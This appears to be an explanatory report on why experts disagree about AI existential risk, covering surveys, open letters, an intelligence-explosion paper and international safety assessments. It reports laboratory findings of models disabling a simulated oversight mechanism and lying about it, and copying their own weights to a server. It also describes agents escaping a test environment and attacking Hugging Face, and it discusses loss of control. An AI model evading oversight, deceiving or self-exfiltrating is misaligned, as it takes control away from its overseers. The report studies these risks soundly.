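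### Interviews, and a test of short readings

In March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI researchers, presenting standard arguments that AI could threaten human existence and asking for their reactions. Field (2025) describes the interviews in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and reports that machine learning researchers preferred technical material written by other machine learning researchers to philosophical material.

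Severin Field used 42 of the interviews to write a survey. He had a language model extract the main objections from the transcripts, then turned the most common ones into nine statements for people to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors from the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the study.

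| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

All the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that they come from only seven people.

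Field found two clusters of opinion. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that the risks are overstated, that an off switch is enough, and that AGI should come soon. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect it to have a drive for self-preservation and wanted more caution. The clusters are correlations between answers, so respondents don't fall neatly into two camps. Overall, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

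Many respondents didn't know AI safety terms. 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

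Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. His data are consistent with this but don't establish it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Some people may also have learned the terms because they were already worried.

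He also ran a small experiment that could have separated cause from effect. The survey software randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts to read, and participants then rated the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a news article about preventing misuse of AI, served as a comparison. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the differences were too small to rule out chance.

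Only 87 people, about 22 per text, reached the last part of the survey, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Participants also read for less than five minutes, which is too little time to get to know a field. The 2023 sceptics are a better test of the effect of familiarity, and their median moved by 0.02 percentage points over two months. They were mostly superforecasters, though, and machine learning researchers might respond differently to the same material.

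### How fast, or with what effect?

Experts could disagree about the future because they expect AI to improve at different speeds, or because they expect different effects once it has improved. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two causes by questioning economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public.

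Respondents estimated the chances of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, using scenarios like those in LEAP. They also forecast the economy, both overall and under each scenario. A person's overall forecast should be the average of their scenario forecasts, weighted by how likely they think each scenario is. A *variance decomposition* estimates how much of the spread in overall forecasts comes from the probabilities people give the scenarios and how much comes from their forecasts under each scenario.

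Three invented economists show the idea. All expect growth of 2% a year unless AI progress is rapid.

| Economist | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 3% | 2.2% |
| B | 40% | 3% | 2.4% |
| C | 20% | 8% | 3.2% |

A disagrees with B about the speed of progress, and agrees with C about the speed but not about its effects. A's forecast differs from B's by 0.2 points and from C's by 1 point.

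Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the long-run economy is mostly about how AI progress would affect it, rather than how fast AI will progress. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress, yet most economists expected growth to stay close to its historical trend. If progress is rapid, economists expect growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, but their individual forecasts for that scenario vary much more than their overall forecasts. Experts also differed more within each group than between groups.

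The design probably exaggerates the result, because the scenarios describe AI in 2030 while the long-run forecasts are for 2050. Two economists who assume the same scenario can still expect very different AI progress over the following twenty years, and the method would count this as disagreement about AI's effects.

The 2023 participants fit the same pattern up to a point. They agreed that powerful AI was coming this century but disagreed about what would follow. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten of the 22 would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe, because such growth would show how powerful AI had become. Eight would lower theirs, some because it would show that people could control such AI. But the sceptics' date of 2450 for AI's dominance is also a belief about pace, at a stage beyond any in the 2030 scenarios.

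### Why argument has changed so little

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD about debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the premises of the AI risk dispute into definitions, facts, causes and morals. Of these, definitions seem to matter least in the institute's project, where everyone answered the same written question. When the organisers replaced existential catastrophe with the death of more than 60% of humanity, the two sides' medians were still 32% and 1%. Loosely defined terms are probably a bigger problem in public debate.

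Moral differences also explain little of the disagreement, since participants were estimating a probability and many on both sides considered the risk too high. Disputed facts matter more, such as whether training tends to produce AI systems that seek power. Researchers can investigate that question, but the forecasts suggest that the evidence people expect by 2030 will leave most of the gap between the two sides in place.

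Different starting assumptions are the best-supported explanation for why the experts still disagree. The economist Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people can't go on disagreeing if they start with the same probabilities and know each other's current estimates and rationality. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that it is doubtful whether people in practice start with the same probabilities. If they don't, they can stay far apart even when they read the evidence in the same way.

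Suppose one person puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 20% and another puts it at 0.1%. Both see a result that they consider four times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. Each should multiply their odds by four, which moves the first person from odds of 0.25 to 1, or 50%, and the second from about 0.001 to 0.004, or 0.4%. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 50.

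In the 2023 project, the sceptical group started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, so they thought a claim of rapid extinction needed extraordinary evidence. The concerned group thought the extraordinary claim was that humans would go on living safely beside something much more intelligent. Past cases can't settle this disagreement, because it is unclear which ones are similar enough to use for comparison.

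Social identity may also contribute to the disagreement. Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each side was whether its own kind of expert would change their minds. If at least three of five named safety researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. If the median superforecaster came to see at least a 5% chance of extinction from AI, the median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1%.

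This could be loyalty, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign that strong new evidence exists. An experiment could help distinguish these explanations by showing participants the same new argument under the name of either a superforecaster or a safety researcher, chosen at random. If the name changed how many people found the argument convincing after reading it in full, something other than its content would be influencing them.

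## Signed statements and jointly written papers

The sceptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 debates never agreed on how likely an AI catastrophe is. Organisers of signed statements avoid such disputes by leaving out any probability, so people with very different estimates can sign the same sentence.

### How a statement gets its signatures

Organisers of a signed statement draft a text, show it to people whose names will attract attention, and remove claims that too many of them reject. Once enough prominent people have signed, they publish the text and invite others to sign. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study of early signatories, reports that the institute had personally approached leading researchers and people in the industry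 and collected hundreds of signatures before publication.

Later signatories can see who has already joined, so their decisions aren't independent. The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the day it launched its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. By August 2026 the total was 134,015.

Removing claims makes a text weaker but lets more people sign it. Suppose an organiser approaches 100 researchers with a text that makes three claims. Eighty of them accept that AI could cause a catastrophe, 50 of those also accept that it could happen within ten years, and 20 of those 50 also want companies to stop training large models now. If people sign only what they fully accept, the complete text gets 20 signatures. Removing the demand to stop raises that to 50, and removing the ten-year date as well raises it to 80, although nobody has changed their mind. The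 80 signatures are evidence about the remaining claim but not about the two that the organiser removed.

"Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement by employees of AI companies, shows how much single words can affect how many people sign. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi identifies three choices that let more people sign. The drafters asked for preparations instead of immediate action, wrote "pace" instead of "pause" or "slow down", and did not spell out the worst outcomes. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted them to write that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research gets out of control. The blogger prefers Soares's version but thinks the word "stop" would have kept many people from signing.

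Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had also helped shape the text's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Five texts compared

| Text | Main claim or request | Signatories or authors | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI labs should stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for six months or longer | Anyone could sign; early names included Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak | How to compare a system's power with GPT-4's, and which safety rules would be enough |
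| Extinction statement, May 2023 | "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war | AI researchers, other public figures and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | How likely extinction is, when it might happen and what to do about it |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and "strong public buy-in" | Anyone could sign; early names included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry | Who decides that there is a consensus, and how to enforce the prohibition |
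| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The US government should support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies at launch | Whether and when to slow down, and with which tools |
| Paper on automated AI research, September 2026 | Automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion, and governments should urgently prepare for one | 22 authors from companies, universities and research institutes | How likely an intelligence explosion is, and how strict the rules should be |

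The pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is the easiest to disagree with because it makes many claims. Besides a pause, it calls for a government moratorium if companies won't pause, safety rules that make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and policies ranging from watermarks on AI output to liability for harm. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune (2023) reported the launch.

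Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority but proposed no policy. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, although none of them had signed the pause letter. Signing it implies believing that the risk is above zero, but a company head can sign it and keep building more powerful systems.

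The Statement on Superintelligence is short too, but it asks for a prohibition. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists five Nobel laureates, evangelical leaders and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff among the prominent signatories, but no head of a leading AI company. The stronger demand apparently deterred the people it would have bound, while attracting politicians and celebrities who had nothing to lose by it.

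Signatories can interpret even a one-sentence statement differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Hardin quotes, described the statement as a requirement for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". The two may disagree only about the word "ban", but a government acting on the statement would have to choose between their readings.

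The signatories also didn't define "broad scientific consensus". A government might get three different answers from a survey of conference authors, a panel of safety specialists and an international assessment. If the organisers had specified a body to judge consensus or a required percentage, they would probably have lost some signatories.

Counting names is a poor way to compare the five texts. The Future of Life Institute accepted signatures from the general public, whereas only employees of AI companies could sign "Pacing the Frontier". Adding up the lists would also count some people more than once. Hinton and Bengio signed the Statement on Superintelligence and co-wrote the September 2026 paper. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic signed "Pacing the Frontier" and co-wrote the same paper.

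### What rivals could jointly write about an intelligence explosion

A paper gives its authors room for reasons and doubts, but they have to agree on far more sentences. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, are 22 people who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, the philosopher Hilary Greaves and the economist Anton Korinek. They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They jointly make four main claims:

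- AI systems are on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it.
- This could trigger an intelligence explosion through better software alone, without better computer chips.
- An intelligence explosion could bring medical cures years or decades earlier. It could also leave society too little time to adapt, cause people to lose control of AI and let one state or company escape every check on its power. At the extreme, the loss of control could lead to human extinction.
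- Governments should urgently find out how far companies have automated their research, develop ways to steer or constrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare for its effects.

The argument rests on a feedback loop, in which AI systems add to the research workforce that builds their successors. Against this, new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Chan and colleagues describe the balance with the equation

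dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. A higher λ means extra labour helps more, and a higher β means ideas get harder to find more quickly. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then speeds up if r = λ/β is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

Estimates of r from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues use the averages, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

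The 17-month estimate depends heavily on r, which nobody knows well. Two of the three estimates of r have 90% ranges that extend below 1. If r were 0.73, the low end of one range, and β stayed the same, each doubling would take about 21% longer than the last, so there would be no explosion. Nine doublings would take about eight years instead of 17 months.

Chan and colleagues also admit that estimates of r may be too high because the data come from years when companies were rapidly adding computing power, which may have caused some of the software progress. The estimates may be too low because most ignore improvements developers make after a model's initial training. Chan and colleagues are equally open about other factors that could slow progress.

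| Possible brake | State of the evidence, according to Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find | Probably wouldn't prevent an explosion, but the data are limited and the models simple |
| Experiments need computing power | Mixed; an explosion looks impossible if experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs |
| Training needs data | Varies by field; AI can test its own code quickly, but biology depends on slow experiments |
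| Some tasks are hard to automate | Fast enough automation could overcome this in theory, but nobody has data on which tasks will remain |
| Some processes take a fixed time | No direct evidence; a training run can take three months or more |

The paper gives no probability for an intelligence explosion. It says that one "could" happen, which someone who thinks it 5% likely and someone who thinks it 95% likely can both accept. AI Impacts asked for a number in its survey, and the median respondent thought the argument for an intelligence explosion had about an even chance of being broadly correct. Readers can therefore learn more from the survey about how strongly researchers believe the argument, and more from the paper about why they believe it.

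The policy advice is firm about its goals but cautious about how to reach them. The paper recommends that governments "consider" standard reports on automated research, outside auditors inside companies, and limits on how fast AI abilities may grow. It does not call for a pause, and it warns that a government could misuse such powers to slow down every company except its favourite.

Some of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. For example, Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that AI writes over 80% of the company's approved code and, in August 2026, completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision. They call the voluntary reporting incomplete and uneven, which is one reason they want governments to consider making it mandatory.

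The names on the paper are still informative. Pachocki is the chief scientist of OpenAI, which is trying to automate AI research, and he agreed in print that doing so could end in a loss of human control. The paper doesn't show that OpenAI's other researchers think so, or that all 22 authors are equally worried.

### Why people signed the pause letter

Struckman and Kupiec, two students at MIT, asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly all the early signatories connected to MIT. They sent 143 emails and 37 people contributed, 21 of whom they interviewed. They wrote the study for a course, without peer review, and had the interviewees approve how it presented them.

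Almost none of the respondents had much hope that the six-month pause would happen, and some didn't think it was the right step. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes described in parts of the letter. But all the respondents thought companies were developing AI too fast.

The signatories agreed with the letter to very different degrees. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought a pause would be "a particularly wise decision". Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter. James Koppel thought it didn't go far enough, because people should not develop powerful AI at all if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

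Most signatories wanted to get someone's attention. Some wanted to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, since a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors. Others wanted to reach regulators or the public. Alan Winfield said a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference but regulators would. The signatories' worries included false information, job losses, people's emotional attachment to chatbots and the power of a few large companies.

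Wired, quoted by MIT News, summarized the study as showing that relatively few of the people behind the letter were worried about a looming threat to humanity. This fairly describes the 37 respondents but may not describe everyone who signed. Three quarters of the people the students contacted did not take part, and signatories with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves. The early signatories may also differ from the tens of thousands who signed later.

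The study does show that a signature can't be taken as agreement with a text, and Vardi's case alone is enough to show this. Some people must also decline to sign a letter because of one demand, even though they accept nearly every other line. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) opens with a disclaimer that the answers may not reflect the signatories' views, so readers can't rely on the organisers' explanations to learn what the signatories meant either.

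### Why signatures can't measure opinion in a field

AI Impacts knows how many researchers it invited to its surveys and how many answered. The organisers of an open letter usually don't know how many people read it and decided not to sign, so the number of signatures doesn't measure what share of a field agrees. Suppose two fields have 20,000 researchers each. In one, 18,000 agree with a statement, but only 1,000 hear about it and sign. In the other, only 1,000 agree, and all of them sign. Both statements get 1,000 signatures, although 90% of the first field agrees and only 5% of the second.

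The share of employees who signed is easier to estimate for "Pacing the Frontier", because the companies' staff numbers are roughly known. According to a count quoted by thezvi, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the first evening. The Google DeepMind figure is probably too high, because the list of signatories includes people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. Signatories made up about 4% of the three workforces combined.

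Some of the 96% of employees who didn't sign hadn't heard of the statement after a few hours, and others may have feared trouble at work, so a missing signature doesn't imply disagreement. The blogger thinks the organisers concentrated on senior staff, so the 4% who signed can't be assumed to represent the rest. The list also includes a recruiter and an account executive, who may know no more about automated research than any other interested reader.

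A missing signature doesn't necessarily mean a lack of concern. Hinton, one of the most worried scientists in the field, didn't sign the pause letter in March 2023, when he was working for Google. After resigning, he told The New York Times in May 2023 that he hadn't wanted to criticise companies publicly before he left.

A signature also doesn't allow for partial agreement, but "Pacing the Frontier" let signatories add comments, and a copy of the public list preserves 70 of them (akrolsmir, 2026). Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he distrusts governments with such powerful technology. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. All three count equally towards the total. Only about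 6% of the 1,134 signatories left a comment, so it is unknown how fully the others agreed.

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many of the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause". That fits the statement, which asks only for the ability to slow down. But he had spoken only to people he knew or could reach, and the comments show that at least a few signatories want a slowdown soon.

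Even the number of signatures depends on how organisers check names. Struckman and Kupiec reported more than 50,000 signatures on the pause letter within two months, but the Future of Life Institute's own page showed 31,810 in August 2026. The lower figure may exclude names the institute couldn't verify. A second sign-up site for the Statement on Superintelligence seemed to check names less strictly and add them to the same total (plex, 2025, *Statement on Superintelligence*). On "Pacing the Frontier", 267 of the first 1,134 signatories were anonymous, so readers can't identify them.

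Recent news also affects how many people sign. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Some people who signed that week might not have signed a month earlier. Signatories who later change their minds also tend to stay on the list, whereas LEAP asks its panelists the same question again.

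### What signatures can establish

A list of names can refute the claim that nobody holds a particular view. If someone says that no serious AI researcher worries about extinction, the signatures of Hinton and Bengio on the extinction statement show otherwise. Surveys also refute the claim, but their respondents are anonymous, so a critic can dismiss them as beginners who guessed. That is harder to do with Hinton and Bengio, who both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

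"Pacing the Frontier" shows that people inside the AI industry also support preparing a slowdown. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, the head of Anthropic and Google's head of AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

Signed statements let people see what their competitors will support in public. A company that fears being the only one to slow down benefits from learning that its rivals' chief scientists share that worry. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave this as his reason for signing. A private survey with the same results would help less, because nobody would know which rivals had agreed.

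Two readers of thezvi's post disagreed about whether signed statements change policy. One, who sometimes talks to policymakers, called such letters very useful because they give politicians cover to act. The other compared them to physicists' petitions against nuclear weapons, which had little influence even though the physicists had built the weapons.

### Critics, refusals and counter-statements

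One common objection is that AI companies benefit from warnings about their own products. Warnings can make a system seem powerful and therefore worth buying, and strict rules might keep smaller competitors out. The objection can't explain everything, since many signatories are academics with no company to protect, and rules on the most advanced systems would apply first to the companies that build them. But it does weaken the evidence from company signatures, especially when a company helped write the text. Listed affiliations can also omit an interest. Chan and colleagues list Dawn Song under the University of California, Berkeley, while the employees' list describes her as a vice president at Meta.

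Another objection is that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing. The first reference in the pause letter is a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues on the dangers of large language models. Within days of the letter's release, the four published a counter-statement arguing that it focused on imaginary future minds and ignored the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University made a similar case in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*.

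The pause letter mentions propaganda and job losses, and most of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec questioned were more concerned about such problems than about extinction. This answers the charge that the signatories don't care about present harms, but not the complaint by Bender and her colleagues about what the letter emphasised. That complaint is harder to answer for the extinction statement, which mentions no other harm from AI.

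Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said publicly in March 2023 that he had not signed the pause letter and disagreed with its premise. A week later, 19 current and former leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published their own letter, in which they acknowledged the risks and called for cooperation on them but did not ask for a pause. One of them, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, later co-wrote the 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion. Both times, he could support research into the dangers without endorsing the pause letter's demand.

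Companies also refuse to sign letters. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, describes another letter from July 2026, about AI models that anyone can download and run. Anthropic didn't sign it, and instead said that it had never advocated a ban on such models, but that people could misuse them for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Readers might otherwise have taken the missing signature as support for a ban.

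Organisers could make their lists more informative with little effort. They could split a text into separate claims and let people sign each one, publish how many people they approached, and invite reasons from those who declined. The signatories would probably look less united, which may be why none of the organisers of these four statements did this.

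## Assessment reports by international expert panels

An international assessment report has to describe both the evidence for a claim and the objections to it, unlike an open letter, which gives people who refuse to sign no room to explain why. Governments or an international body give the panel a *mandate*, which sets the subject and often rules out policy advice. The organisers choose named experts, who review published research instead of giving their own estimates. Outside experts, governments and sometimes companies comment on drafts, and a rule agreed in advance determines what happens when contributors can't settle a dispute.

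An assessment report is better evidence about the state of research than a poll or a petition, but it is less useful for estimating how many experts hold a view because the panel doesn't tally experts' opinions.

### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, the countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England agreed to support a shared scientific report on advanced AI, and the UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) appeared in January 2025, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) appeared in February 2026. Both review research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, and neither recommends policies.

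The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedures for the first edition. Each participating government nominates one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. The Chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, and has the final say on scope, content and wording. For the 2026 edition, he led a writing team of more than 30 people.

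The government nominees are a mix of researchers and officials. In July 2025 the member list for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* included a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, France's national coordinator for AI, a lawyer at the US Department of Commerce and the chief technology officer of Sony. The panel is a way for governments to comment, not a sample of expert opinion.

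Giving one person so much power could be a problem, since Bengio has strong public views. He signed the Statement on Superintelligence and co-wrote the September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion. But he also worked with people who disagree with him. The senior advisers for both editions include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as Thomas Dietterich, who refused to take the AI Impacts survey, and Arvind Narayanan, who criticised the pause letter. Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor helped write both editions.

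Each edition has a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of any particular contributor or government (the wording in 2026 is "not necessarily"), so an adviser's name in the report doesn't show that the adviser agrees with the text. In that respect, being listed as an adviser commits a person to less than signing a letter does, and the report is only a weak case of what Miller calls joint acceptance.

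The industry reviewers of the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. They had no vote, and the writers used reviewers' comments "where appropriate". The published list names the companies but doesn't include the changes they asked for, so readers can't tell from it how much influence the companies had.

If the advisory panel can't agree, Bengio decides. The procedures let panel members who still object have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix, but don't give this right to the writers, senior advisers or companies. The overview page for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) still described this option in July 2025, after work on the second edition had begun. Neither edition lists an appendix of dissenting views in its table of contents.

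Both editions acknowledge disagreement in the main text instead. In 2025 the contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". In 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that contributors differed on how fast AI will improve, how severe the risks may become and whether safeguards will be adequate. They also reported "a high degree of convergence" on the core findings, including that current ways of managing risk are improving but insufficient. They cite no vote or poll, so "high" could mean almost all contributors or only a comfortable majority.

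The United States had a nominee for the first edition of the International AI Safety Report but is not among the 29 countries listed in the second. Bengio confirmed that it had declined to back the report. Since nominees only advise, the withdrawal couldn't block publication, but the report lost the support of a country whose companies build many of the leading systems.

### Four versions of 2030

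Bengio and colleagues write that progress between now and 2030 "could slow or plateau", "continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically". They illustrate this range with four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off around 1960 |
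| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can operate a computer but are poor at learning new skills | Antibiotic discovery, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that can complete many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at mental work, though robots mostly still lag behind | DNA sequencing, which improved faster and faster from 2000 to 2020 |

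The writers assign no probabilities to the scenarios and say there is little expert consensus on which is most likely, but they quote forecasts on narrower questions. In one pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% that six years of AI progress would soon happen in two, and superforecasters gave 8%.

Even with more than 100 contributors, the chapter gives two very different figures for how much computing power could go into training the largest models by 2030, one 125 times as much and the other roughly 3,000 times. At the recent growth rate it reports, about fivefold a year, computing power would reach the lower figure after three years and the higher one after five. The lower figure may be meant as a cautious forecast and the higher one as a simple extension of the trend, but readers who see only one will get a very different impression from those who see only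 the other.

### Loss of control

The 2026 edition defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining it extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would need abilities that could undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a setting that gives them the opportunity.

The evidence on abilities came mostly from laboratories. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In another test, a model copied what it was told were its own code and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to a new server. But AI agents still lost track of long tasks, and models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power.

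A harmful tendency can arise in training without anyone intending it. Researchers trained one AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned to go to that location rather than to collect the coin, but the two behaviors looked the same during training.

A system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks. Companies may also give AI systems more access than is safe because caution takes time and money.

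The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) describes how experts disagree about loss of control over AI, but doesn't estimate how likely it is. Some experts consider it implausible, because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others find even human extinction plausible. The report attributes the disagreement to different expectations about AI's future abilities, its behaviour and the settings in which people will use it.

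This account of the disagreement is more useful to researchers than an average would be, because it shows what to investigate. But it doesn't show how common each view is, since "some experts" could mean 5% of them or 90%. The AI Impacts survey at least reports how many of its own respondents are worried.

### Did the experts agree only because the wording is vague?

Critics often object that expert panels reach agreement by settling for statements nobody could reject. Readers can test this by asking what would prove a passage in a report wrong.

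The sentence about progress to 2030 rules out almost nothing, because it would fit progress that stops, slows, continues or accelerates. The four scenarios are specific enough for people to recognise in 2030 which one came closest, but the contributors gave no probabilities, so they can't be wrong about them either. Bengio could have asked each contributor to divide 100% among the scenarios and published the spread of answers. That would have shown the disagreement without forcing anyone to compromise.

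The executive summary is much firmer on loss of control: "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks". A single system permanently escaping human control would have refuted this claim. The claim stayed in even though the advisers who reviewed the draft included people with views on AI as different as Hinton's and Narayanan's, so the review process didn't remove every claim that could turn out to be false.

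The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 soon tested that claim. People stopped OpenAI's agents, so the attack wasn't a loss of control under the report's strict definition, and the claim survived. But that definition requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, so only a disaster could clearly refute the claim. The objection about vagueness therefore applies to the forecast but mostly not to the description of existing systems, as one would expect if experts share evidence about the present but not about the future.

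### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to write yearly assessments of AI's opportunities, risks and effects. UN News (2026) describes the panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. According to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington, they come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations.

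The General Assembly appointed all 40 members of the UN panel in February 2026. As Euronews reported in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026), 117 countries voted in favour, including China and Russia. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. For the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel, by contrast, a single government or organisation chose each member.

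The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on July 1, 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It covers seven areas, including the economy, security, human rights and child safety, so it is broader than the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Bengio's team had dropped topics such as bias, privacy and copyright from that report, partly to avoid duplicating the UN's work. The panel's next annual report is due in time for a second dialogue in New York in May 2027.

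Maria Ressa, a journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, said that it included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* reports the findings that there are no scientific guarantees against AI agents violating instructions and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. People with very different estimates of the risk can agree that there is no guarantee. The lack of a guarantee matters for a regulator deciding whether to demand proof of safety, but it doesn't show that the panel thinks catastrophe is likely.

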